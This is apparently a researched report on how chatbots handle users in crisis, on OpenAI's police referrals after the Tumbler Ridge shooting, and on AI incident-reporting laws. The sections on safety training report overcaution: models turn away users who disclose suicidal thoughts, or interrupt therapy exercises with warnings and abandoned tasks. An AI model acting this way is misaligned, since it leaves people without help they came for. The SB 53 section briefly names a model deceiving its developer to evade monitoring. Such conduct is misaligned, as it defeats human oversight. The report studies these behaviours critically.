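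Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and gave Transluce anonymized patterns, but not the conversations, to make its simulated users talk more like real ones. Both companies and Google DeepMind also let Transluce compare their consumer apps with the *API*, which software developers use to reach a model directly. Most outside testers use the API because it is easier to automate. The apps showed banners with crisis resources but were otherwise not generally safer than the API.

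The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they did more to connect users with other people. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2–36% of the relevant conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could access the oldest models only through the API, so those models may have behaved differently in the apps that people used at the time.

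Many of the remaining problems arose when a user presented the situation as a practical task. Models still wrote stories about suicide with details suggesting that the user was the main character, and they occasionally helped with farewell notes. Older models were more likely to provide this material without urging the user to seek support. Axios reports that a model may now do both in the same reply. Such a reply would pass a test that checked only for a helpline number.

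Even a test of this size can miss rare failures. It included an average of about 650 conversations per variant, and only some were about suicide. If a model made no dangerous mistake in 650 conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 220 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, there would be more than 5,000 failures among 1.2 million people a week. The real number is probably lower, because Transluce chose unusually difficult users, but the test can't show how much lower.

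OpenAI told Axios that the results showed "encouraging progress", and Anthropic said such reports help it see where its safeguards can improve. Google said Gemini was continuing to get better. None of the three companies committed to a specific change in its statement.

### Parent alerts in ChatGPT for Teens

A narrower test did lead to a small change. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts about suicide, self-harm, violence and eating disorders. Common Sense Media, a child safety nonprofit, tested the product through its Youth AI Safety Institute.

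The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Testers posing as teenagers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. After the launch, ChatGPT gave no crisis resource in more than a quarter of the cases that called for one.

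Differences in method may explain why this seems to contradict Nepal and colleagues, who found that every chatbot recommended outside help in every conversation. Their simulated users all disclosed suicidal thoughts, while the institute's prompts covered many conditions, including eating disorders. Nepal and colleagues also counted advice to talk to a friend, while the institute counted only referrals to a hotline, a professional or a medical resource.

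To test parent alerts, the institute's testers posed as teenagers in crisis on more than a dozen new accounts, for between five minutes and an hour. They also watched for alerts during the weeks they spent sending the main set of prompts.

| Accounts linked to a parent | What testers sent | Alerts | When they arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new free accounts | Explicit crisis conversations of up to an hour | 0 | – |
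| One paid account, before the launch | 990 prompts, 541 calling for a crisis resource | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| One paid account, after the launch | 450 prompts, 251 calling for a crisis resource | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

How soon the first alert follows the first disclosure matters more than the number of alerts per prompt, since a parent doesn't need a separate alert for every prompt. The first alert took hours or days on the account tested before the launch, and never came on the new accounts. News coverage such as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) emphasized the low number of alerts per prompt.

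The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on how long an account has been discussing sensitive topics, not on how serious a message is. This is plausible but not established, because the accounts that produced alerts were also paid, had sent hundreds more prompts, and had been linked to a parent for much longer.

When OpenAI reviewed a draft of the assessment, it told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It later told reporters that it needs this time to check the parent's identity, and that it has committed to sending alerts within an hour once accounts are linked. The institute replied that some of its new accounts had been linked for more than three hours, but didn't say how many. OpenAI's explanation may account for some of the missing alerts, but not all of them.

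OpenAI has since added the waiting period to its help pages. This helps parents, who might otherwise assume that the alerts start immediately, but not a teenager who is in danger during the first three hours.

Neither OpenAI nor the institute has published evidence on whether alerts protect children. The institute treated a missing alert as a failure, but one of its fictional teenagers, Amara, lived with an abusive father and warned ChatGPT that he might kill her if it contacted him. Alerting him might have been the most dangerous response. To judge the feature, OpenAI would need to know how often parents respond with help, how often they respond with anger, and how many alerts are false alarms.

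The institute tested ChatGPT before and after the launch, but OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in between, so the new teen settings may not have caused every difference. The institute also didn't measure how often its raters agreed.

### What chatbots do after a user declines help

Nearly all of these tests score a chatbot higher for recommending help, and since January 2026 California law has required companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Nepal and colleagues tested how chatbots respond when a scripted user turns that help down. Their results show that a chatbot's ranking depends heavily on which behavior testers count.

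| Chatbot | Replies urging outside help after a refusal | Replies asking about safety after a refusal | Replies asking about safety after a change of subject | Conversations with a new referral after a change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 1.6% | 34.0% |
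| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 22.7% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help longer than any other chatbot but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped recommending help almost immediately but asked about safety in every reply. ChatGPT's default model also asked about safety until the user brought up medieval history, after which it almost never asked again.

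The chatbots responded more strongly to more serious danger, but mostly after the change of subject. They then made a new referral in 68% of conversations that had begun with a statement of suicidal intent, compared with 40% of those that had begun with a passive wish to be dead. Before the change of subject, they persisted through only about 1.3 more refusals when the user had stated intent.

Chatbots that gave up sooner on urging users to call someone were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. This concerns Nepal and colleagues because people trained in suicide prevention learn to connect someone with help, not to become their main support. But a person who has just refused to call anyone might stop talking if the chatbot kept insisting.

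The newer versions of two OpenAI models persisted through about half as many user refusals as their predecessors did. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Transluce's finding that newer models are safer, because Transluce's simulated users didn't follow a script of repeated refusals. A developer's models could improve on most published tests while getting worse at something those tests don't measure.

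Nepal and colleagues accessed the models through the API, without the instructions that companies add in their apps. Transluce's comparison of apps and APIs suggests that this is a smaller problem than it might seem. Nepal and colleagues also worded the user's refusals the same way every time, which is a more serious problem because real people soften, explain or take back a refusal, and a chatbot might respond differently if they did.

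### Whether safety training can make replies worse

If some recommended replies do harm, a higher safety score could mean worse care. BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* that this already happens in therapy exercises. They tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which patients deliberately relive a frightening memory until it frightens them less. Distress is part of the treatment, but when simulated patients became upset, the models tended to calm or reassure them, which interrupts the exercise.

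Three other language models graded the replies. All four tested models scored at least 0.91 out of 1 for acknowledging the patient's feelings, but in the most severe scenarios, three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness. In a second set of exercises, from cognitive behavioral therapy, some models abandoned the task or added safety warnings instead of helping the patient question a distorted thought.

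These results are a good reason not to judge a therapy product by how caring it sounds, but they are weaker evidence against how ChatGPT treats people in crisis. Someone reliving a trauma alone at night has no therapist to keep the exercise safe, so calming them down may be right. No patients took part, so the harm in the paper's title is a prediction. Comparing four finished models also can't show how much of the problem comes from safety training rather than the rest of their training.

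*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that safety training can misfire. The researchers gave eight models online posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including 1,504 from a Reddit support forum. One small model, Phi-4-mini, failed to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on their source. Most of the other models rarely refused.

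The researchers then searched some of the models for an internal pattern that appears when a model refuses a harmful request, such as one for help with a crime. The same pattern seemed to contribute to refusals when users had only said they were suffering. A model that learns to refuse harmful requests may therefore also learn to turn away people who are at risk.

When Goel and colleagues suppressed the pattern, the models engaged more instead of refusing, but their replies were not reliably safer and were sometimes riskier. Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts had similarly mixed effects. Goel and colleagues also gave the models instructions, written with clinicians' help, on how to acknowledge distress, ask about safety and suggest support. These instructions reduced both refusals and risky replies.

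A developer could apply this result quickly, since instructions are much easier to change than a model's training. But "risky" here means that a small language model found at least one fault from a checklist of 29. The experiment shows that the instructions produced replies closer to what clinicians recommend, but not that those replies would have made anyone safer.

### What outside tests add, and what simulated users can't show

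Outside testers can choose questions that a company doesn't want to ask and publish answers it doesn't like. Transluce released its transcripts, simulated users and scoring rules, so other researchers can check its judgments, which they can't do with OpenAI's figures.

No tester is completely independent, though. Transluce needed the companies' cooperation to make its simulations realistic, and published a template of the agreements it signed with them. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that the institute gets some of its money from makers of products it evaluates. Both organizations still published unflattering results.

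Tests that cover several companies also give developers a better comparison. OpenAI's rise from 77% to 91% compares ChatGPT only with an earlier version of itself. A developer whose newest model reinforced delusions in 36% of Transluce's conversations could see that another company's model did so in only 2%. Because every model faces the same simulated users, this comparison is fairer than the ones in letters to doctors, who can object that their patients are sicker.

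Simulation also partly solves the problem of the counterfactual, because testers can start the same conversation again with another model and compare the replies. They can do this thousands of times without putting anyone at risk.

The simulated user's reaction is also made up. If the simulated user writes "I'll call my sister" after one reply but not after another, the difference may only reflect how the model playing the user predicts people will behave. Data from real chats can make simulated users sound more realistic, but it can't show whether people like the simulated user actually call their sisters.

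BN and colleagues cite a study in which popular character-based chatbots talked with language models playing patients. Of these conversations, 34.4% led to psychological deterioration in the simulated patients, as measured by standard questionnaires for conditions such as depression. The finding is a reason to look for the same effect in people, but a developer can't use it to estimate how many people a chatbot has harmed.

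Clinicians, by contrast, judge a treatment by people's symptoms, daily functioning and safety over time, as *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (2026) points out. AI companies know their own measures fall short of this. In March 2026, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies, brought together more than 50 people from AI companies, mental health organizations and research groups. Its *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* (2026), based partly on what company representatives said there, lists "evaluating outcomes that actually matter" among the companies' challenges.

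*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) reports that the participants broadly agreed it isn't enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own standards. They wanted shared tests, and some suggested that a trusted third party hold sensitive conversation data and make it available to researchers. Outsiders could then check figures such as OpenAI's 65% drop. To find out whether the users were any safer, the third party would also need their consent to follow up with them or link their conversations to health records.

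## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and OpenAI's referrals to police

In February 2026, OpenAI learned that an 18-year-old user it had banned eight months earlier had killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI staff had discussed reporting her ChatGPT conversations to the police, but the company had decided not to.

Within two weeks of the shooting, government ministers were pressing OpenAI to respond. The attack gave the company a strong reason to change its rule for when to call the police, but a single attack provides little evidence about what the new rule should be.

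### From the ban to the apology

In June 2025, the user described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed alerting Canadian police, according to The Decoder, which summarizes reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The Standard reports that some of them thought the conversations pointed to real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to contact the authorities. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

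On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school. The next day, OpenAI officials met a representative of the provincial government to discuss opening an office in Canada. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that they had scheduled the meeting before the shooting. The Post Millennial reports that OpenAI did not mention the account at the meeting and that, according to the province, the company did not ask for help reaching the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) until the day after the meeting. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the RCMP confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the shooting.

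Once the shooter's name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. The company has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it had missed her. OpenAI gave the police this account too.

On February 24, four federal ministers met OpenAI representatives in Ottawa. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, said afterward that the government would make changes itself if the company didn't do so very quickly (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). Two days later, OpenAI's vice president of global policy sent Canada's AI minister a letter listing commitments (O'Leary, 2026).

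In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in a letter to its local newspaper. "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement," he wrote (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

### The old and new criteria

In June 2025, OpenAI reported users to the police only if their conversations showed a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary wrote that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the shooter's account.

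The new criteria still require an imminent and credible risk, but reviewers can now refer someone who hasn't mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation can lead to a referral:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and do for signs of danger.
2. Trained reviewers read flagged conversations in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
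3. In a small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk using structured criteria.
4. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

Any of these steps can miss a dangerous user. Looser criteria at the last step don't affect users whom the automated systems never flag, so it matters that O'Leary also promised to check those systems' thresholds periodically.

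O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the shooter's account to police if it discovered the account today. This may be true, but anyone who knows about the shooting will find the shooter's messages more alarming than reviewers did in June 2025. A fairer test would be to disguise the identifying details, mix the account in with others from the same month, and give them all to reviewers who don't know which one is the shooter's. Canadian officials can't easily judge for themselves. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

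### What the shooting changed

In a letter written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary said OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months ago". If this is accurate, the shooting can't have caused the change. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the change took effect and got no answer.

O'Leary attributes the change to advice from mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts. Earlier violence may also have contributed. When OpenAI previously described its referral policy in public, the news media were covering violent incidents reportedly linked to ChatGPT, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut, according to Gizmodo.

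Other changes came after the shooting. *OpenAI Faces Pressure After Canadian Shooting* (2026) reports that in March Altman agreed to review cases OpenAI had flagged in the past. In October, OpenAI announced new limits on how ChatGPT discusses violence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*).

| Change | When | Could the shooting have prompted it? |
|---|---|---|
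| More flexible criteria for referrals | "Several months" before February 26, 2026 | No, if the date is accurate |
| Direct contacts with Canadian police | Promised February 26 | Yes, at the ministers' request |
| Better detection of banned users who return | Promised February 26 | Yes, after OpenAI found the second account |
| Review of past flagged cases | Promised in March | Yes |
| Less detail about past mass attacks, for all users | Announced October 30 | Possibly |
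| Automatic ending of chats that fixate on violence | Announced October 30 | Possibly |

The shooting and the political pressure that followed seem to have led to several new commitments, but not to the change most relevant to the case.

If OpenAI loosened its referral criteria months before the shooting, then for a time its records contained an account that it now says met the new standard. Nobody appears to have gone back to check earlier cases against that standard. Altman's promised review would fill this gap. Repeating the review whenever the criteria change would be sensible, since otherwise a new rule protects people only from users whom the company flags later.

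A ban can also make it harder to learn what someone does next. After OpenAI closed the first account, it could no longer monitor a person it considered dangerous unless it could recognize her when she came back.

### Whether a call would have prevented the shooting

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). There is evidence for and against this counterfactual claim.

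Police had already gone to the shooter's home several times over her mental health, most recently in spring 2025. On one visit they seized guns, which they later returned to the lawful owner. US prosecutors allege that she discussed preparations for the attack with a man online from November 2025 onward. If she began planning only then, police might not have found a plan if they had visited in June. OpenAI's reviewers may also have applied the old criteria correctly.

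However, a referral would have given the police new information. Their visit that spring had concerned self-harm, while the conversations with ChatGPT described violence against others. Officers who knew about both might have watched her more closely or opposed the return of the guns. When OpenAI decided that the risk was not imminent, it presumably didn't know about the police visits or the guns, which would have made the conversations more worrying.

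So a call could have prevented the shooting, but nobody can say how likely that was.

### Why one attack can't set a threshold

A rule for referring users to the police can fail by missing someone who goes on to attack people or by reporting someone who never would have. The shooting drew attention to one failure of the first kind. It did not show how many harmless people had written similar things to ChatGPT, because nothing happened afterward to bring them to anyone's attention.

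Both numbers matter. Suppose OpenAI reviews 10,000 accounts, and 10 of them belong to people who will attack someone. It can choose between a strict rule and a looser one.

| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred to police | 200 | 1,000 |
| Future attackers referred | 4 | 6 |
| Other people referred | 196 | 994 |
| Future attackers missed | 6 | 4 |
| Share of referrals that involve a future attacker | 2% | 0.6% |

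The looser rule catches two more attackers and wrongly refers 798 more people, or 399 for each additional attacker.

Both rules miss some attackers. After an attack by one of them, the public would learn that the company had reviewed the account and had not referred it to the police, and the company would come under pressure to refer more people. This would happen under either rule, so the pressure doesn't show that the threshold was wrong. The company could avoid it only by referring all 10,000 people.

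Police may not stop every attacker referred to them. If they stop half, the strict rule prevents two attacks and the looser rule prevents three. But the looser rule gives police five times as many cases. If this leaves them so little time for each case that they stop only a quarter of the attackers, the looser rule prevents 1.5 attacks on average, fewer than the strict rule's two.

The choice also depends on how a referral affects the 798 others. If an officer checks some records and closes the file, many people would accept that to prevent one more attack. They might feel differently if the police arrested some of the 798 or searched their homes.

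News of a single attack, like the letters about overdose deaths, can still make people act and expose specific faults. The second account showed a flaw in OpenAI's system for spotting returning users, which the company could start fixing without statistics. But it needs rates to decide how many people to refer to police.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

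*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the announcement didn't break the referrals down by country or type of threat, or give the number that led to arrests or charges. The announcement also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so readers can't tell whether the looser criteria had increased referrals. It gave no denominator either, such as the number of users or conversations.

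Comparing the number of referrals with the number of accounts staff reviewed would show how selective staff were. Comparing it with ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users would not help much, as 200 referrals would be about one for every four million users. Neither comparison would show how well staff chose whom to refer. Under the strict rule in the example, staff refer 200 people, including four of the ten attackers, but under a much worse rule they could refer 200 people and miss all ten.

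To support its claim about disrupting plots, OpenAI linked to two news reports. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about murdering his son, aged eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

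The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have led to the arrest of a man who would never have acted on what he wrote. It was probably not one of the 200, because his detention began around June 20, 54 days before August 13 and before the quarter began.

The other report is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Cyberstalking can be frightening and dangerous, but it doesn't necessarily involve a violent plot. Two cases chosen by the company would be weak evidence for a claim about more than 200 referrals, even if both were clear successes.

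OpenAI also promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, it is meant to address how well the company's safeguards work, and will include anonymized examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI hasn't committed to specific figures.

Referral counts should be easy to include. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page already gives half-yearly totals for other contacts with authorities, including 28 emergency government requests for user data between January and June 2026.

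A series of counts could still mislead. Referrals might rise from one report to the next because more users are dangerous, ChatGPT has more users, detection has improved or OpenAI has loosened its criteria again. OpenAI could measure the effect of a change in criteria, without help from the police, by applying the old and new criteria to the same random sample of reviewed accounts and publishing how many it would refer under each.

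### What the police would need to report back

OpenAI can count the accounts it reviews and refers, but it can't tell which of them belong to future attackers. For that, it would need the police to answer several questions about each referral:

- Did they identify the person, and did they find weapons, a plan or a history of violence?
- What did they do in response, from closing the file to making an arrest?
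- Did the person attack anyone in the next year or two?
- Did the referral itself cause harm, such as a wrongful arrest or an injury during a police visit?

A company could have answers to the first two questions within weeks, soon enough to influence the next version of the criteria. Answering the third would take much longer and depend on very few cases. If 0.6% of referrals involved a future attacker, as under the looser rule in the example, 800 referrals a year would include about five. A company could learn sooner from how often police found a weapon and a plan, although finding both is only a rough sign that an attack was likely.

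To learn how many attackers it misses, OpenAI would also need information about people it reviewed but didn't refer. Checking a small random sample of them against later criminal charges wouldn't be enough. In the example, the strict rule leaves six attackers among 9,800 unreferred accounts, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one on average. OpenAI could find missed attackers more efficiently by sampling mostly the cases that reviewers had found hardest to decide, and only a few of the others.

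Giving the police a list of these people would defeat the purpose of not referring them. An independent body could instead match the records and return only totals. Some participants in Partnership on AI's discussions proposed a similar approach for data on suicide.

Even complete follow-up on referrals would not show whether they prevented violence. If a referred person never attacks anyone, the police may have prevented an attack, or there may have been none to prevent. The review of past cases that Altman promised could help, because it should identify people who met today's criteria but whom OpenAI didn't report at the time. Their later records would give some idea of how often such people become violent when nobody calls the police.

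### Privacy and public safety

OpenAI kept a high threshold because broader alerts could cause unintended harm, according to The Standard. This is a serious argument, because people write about violence to ChatGPT when they are working on a novel, trying to understand the news, or angry at someone they will never hurt. In the example, 99.4% of the people referred under the looser rule would not have attacked anyone. Staff at a private company would also have read the conversations of all 10,000.

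A user whom OpenAI reports to police may not find out until an officer arrives. The company lets users appeal bans, but its description of the process doesn't mention appeals against referrals. OpenAI also can't control what happens after it passes on a name, and police forces differ greatly in how they treat suspects. The complaint from the Brazilian farmer's lawyer shows another danger, which is that a violent message can look very different depending on whether ChatGPT had just asked the user to continue a story.

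Looser referral rules could make people less safe. If users believe that ChatGPT may report them, some who have violent thoughts will stop mentioning them. OpenAI would then receive fewer warnings, and the model would have fewer chances to calm someone down or suggest help. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

OpenAI had banned the shooter before the attack for misusing its models "in furtherance of violent activities", as BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports, and some of its staff wanted to call the police. The public-safety argument for calling is that a conversation too vague to justify an arrest may still be worth passing on if the police can combine it with what they know about weapons or earlier incidents. Requiring proof of an imminent attack sets too high a bar, because a company can rarely get that proof from a chat.

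Eby wants a single national standard for referrals to police because he thinks companies can't be trusted to set their own thresholds, especially when they face no consequences for getting them wrong. Giansante makes a similar argument in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, noting that banks and health professionals already have legal duties to report certain dangers. He believes companies' incentives will continue to favor inaction without such duties.

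That was probably true in June 2025, when a referral could upset users and not making one had no consequences for the company. It is less clear now, because OpenAI faces more than 30 lawsuits over the shooting. If a company can be sued for each attack it fails to report, but seldom for reporting a harmless person, it has reason to refer far too many people.

A national standard could correct for incentives in either direction, but a government would know no better than OpenAI where to set the threshold. But it could find out more easily, because it could require the police to record the outcome of each referral.

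## Incident reporting under law and in public databases

Europe, California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain kinds of harm to a government. Incident reports start with the harm itself, which a company's own data seldom covers. But developers can report only harm they have heard about, and these laws mostly send information from companies to officials. They do much less to help developers learn what happened to their users.

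| Rule | What developers report | Who receives it | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread harms | August 2026, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| EU code of practice, Commitment 9 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Underlying legal duty since August 2025 |
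| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving the most capable models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| California, SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals | Office of Suicide Prevention | Once a year | First report due July 2027 |

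### The two European rules

Article 73 covers *high-risk* systems, such as software that employers use to choose between job applicants. A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health or property, a disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of fundamental rights. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer, or in some cases the organization using the system, becomes aware of it. The developer must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

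Developers must also tell the authorities before starting any investigation that alters the system and could obscure the cause. This rule is sensible for AI because a company under pressure may replace a model before anyone has worked out what went wrong.

However, Article 73 may apply to few systems for another year. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, keeps Article 73's start date of August 2, 2026, but postpones the rules that define high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Until those rules apply, it is unclear which systems a developer would have to report on.

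Even then, Article 73 will probably miss most of the harms that concern chatbot developers. The act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit and policing, but not general conversation, so a suicide after weeks of talking to a chatbot would normally fall outside Article 73.

The EU's AI Act also has a separate rule that matters more to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), reports under the code must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and any corrective action. Developers must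 also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Signatories must also look for incidents by monitoring news coverage, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users and other outsiders a clear way to report harm. This rule does more than any other in the table to help developers discover harm.

Neither European rule gives developers much information about incidents at other companies. National authorities must pass Article 73 reports on to the European Commission, but the article contains nothing about warning other developers. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system for the authorities. A developer could still learn about another company's incident from the news stories and databases that the code requires it to monitor.

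### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 covers a narrower set of events, which it calls *critical safety incidents*. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as injury or death caused by a loss of control over a model or by the theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

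Neither a suicide nor the Tumbler Ridge shooting would normally meet this definition. The requirement to warn the authorities within 24 hours when lives are in danger applies only to critical safety incidents, so it doesn't oblige a company to report a user who threatens violence.

SB 53 returns some information to developers. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with names removed and details combined. Other developers may not learn much from it, because only a few companies build models this capable. If one of them reported that its model had tricked a monitoring system, the office might have to leave out how the trick worked to avoid identifying the company, and other developers would need that detail to check their own monitoring.

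After amendments negotiated by the governor, New York's RAISE Act resembles the California law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The new office that receives the reports will also publish a yearly report. A shorter deadline helps officials respond to an emergency but does little for learning, because a company seldom knows the root cause of a failure after three days. The European code's approach is better, because developers file a quick first report and a fuller one later.

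### Counting crisis referrals

SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, requires companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services and to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made in the previous calendar year. Companies must also describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data on its website.

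The number of referrals is a poor process measure because it has no denominator. If one chatbot refers 9,000 of its 10,000 suicidal users to a crisis line and another refers 9,000 of its 90,000, both companies would report 9,000 referrals. The law requires companies to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking, so they should have some estimate of how many users were at risk, but they don't have to report it.

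The referral count also depends on how often a chatbot repeats a referral. If a user turns down help ten times, a chatbot that gives the hotline number once makes one referral, while one that repeats it after every refusal makes 11. Tests of crisis responses have found differences nearly this large between chatbots.

The figures will be public, so companies will be able to compare themselves with their rivals. But a high count could mean that a chatbot is careful, that it has many users in crisis, or that it shows the hotline number to people who don't need it. If journalists or lawmakers began to treat high counts as good, a company could raise its count without helping anyone.

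The count might still expose a serious failure. If a company's referrals fell by half while its number of users stayed the same, someone should ask whether its detection system had broken. The warning would come late, since a report due in July 2027 covers events from six to 18 months earlier. Rival developers may find the descriptions of companies' procedures more useful than the numbers, since they could copy a good procedure.

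Lawmakers could improve the measure with little extra effort by also requiring companies to report how many users were identified as at risk and how many clicked to call or chat with a counselor. A click is one step closer to an outcome than a referral is, though it isn't an outcome itself.

### Who finds the incidents

Anyone, including a developer's competitors, can read public incident databases. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs another, which gathers news headlines about AI from around the world.

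These databases are useful for finding examples but hard to learn from in aggregate. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that most entries are news events, and that entries can concern any AI system. Counting them mainly shows how often journalists write about a kind of problem. One entry describes police in New Orleans using facial recognition software that the city had banned. The harm came from the decision to use the software, so the developer can learn little from the entry about how the software behaves.

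Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AI Incident Database to look for signs that organizations do what regulations require after an AI system causes harm. From 1,365 records they selected 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026, leaving out scams, misinformation and deliberate misuse. They judged whether each organization had met its duties using automated keyword searches of the published accounts and details such as who had discovered the problem.

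Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of an official report in 82.9% of the incidents to which they considered Article 73 relevant. This figure does not measure how often companies broke the law, because the study appeared in May 2026, before Article 73 applied to anyone. They also acknowledge that missing evidence can reflect gaps in the public record; a news story, for example, may not mention a report that a company did make.

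They also found that organizations discovered only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%) through their own monitoring. The rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits. Companies probably catch a larger share than this, because problems they find and fix quietly don't appear in public databases. But outsiders were usually the first to notice the harms that did become public, which supports the European code's requirement that developers look beyond their own data.

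Mumtaz and colleagues also found that 87.5% of the incidents discovered internally showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's rule on monitoring, compared with 5.3% of other incidents. They suggest that better monitoring could greatly improve compliance, but warn that organizations with good monitoring may be better run in general. A simpler reason to discount the comparison is that they judged compliance with the monitoring rule partly by how an incident was discovered, so incidents discovered internally were very likely to score higher.

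### Lessons from medicine and transport

Other industries have collected incident reports for decades. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the design of 11 systems, covering medicine, transport, digital security and AI. They argue that AI needs similar reporting because testing before release can't anticipate everything people will do with a model.

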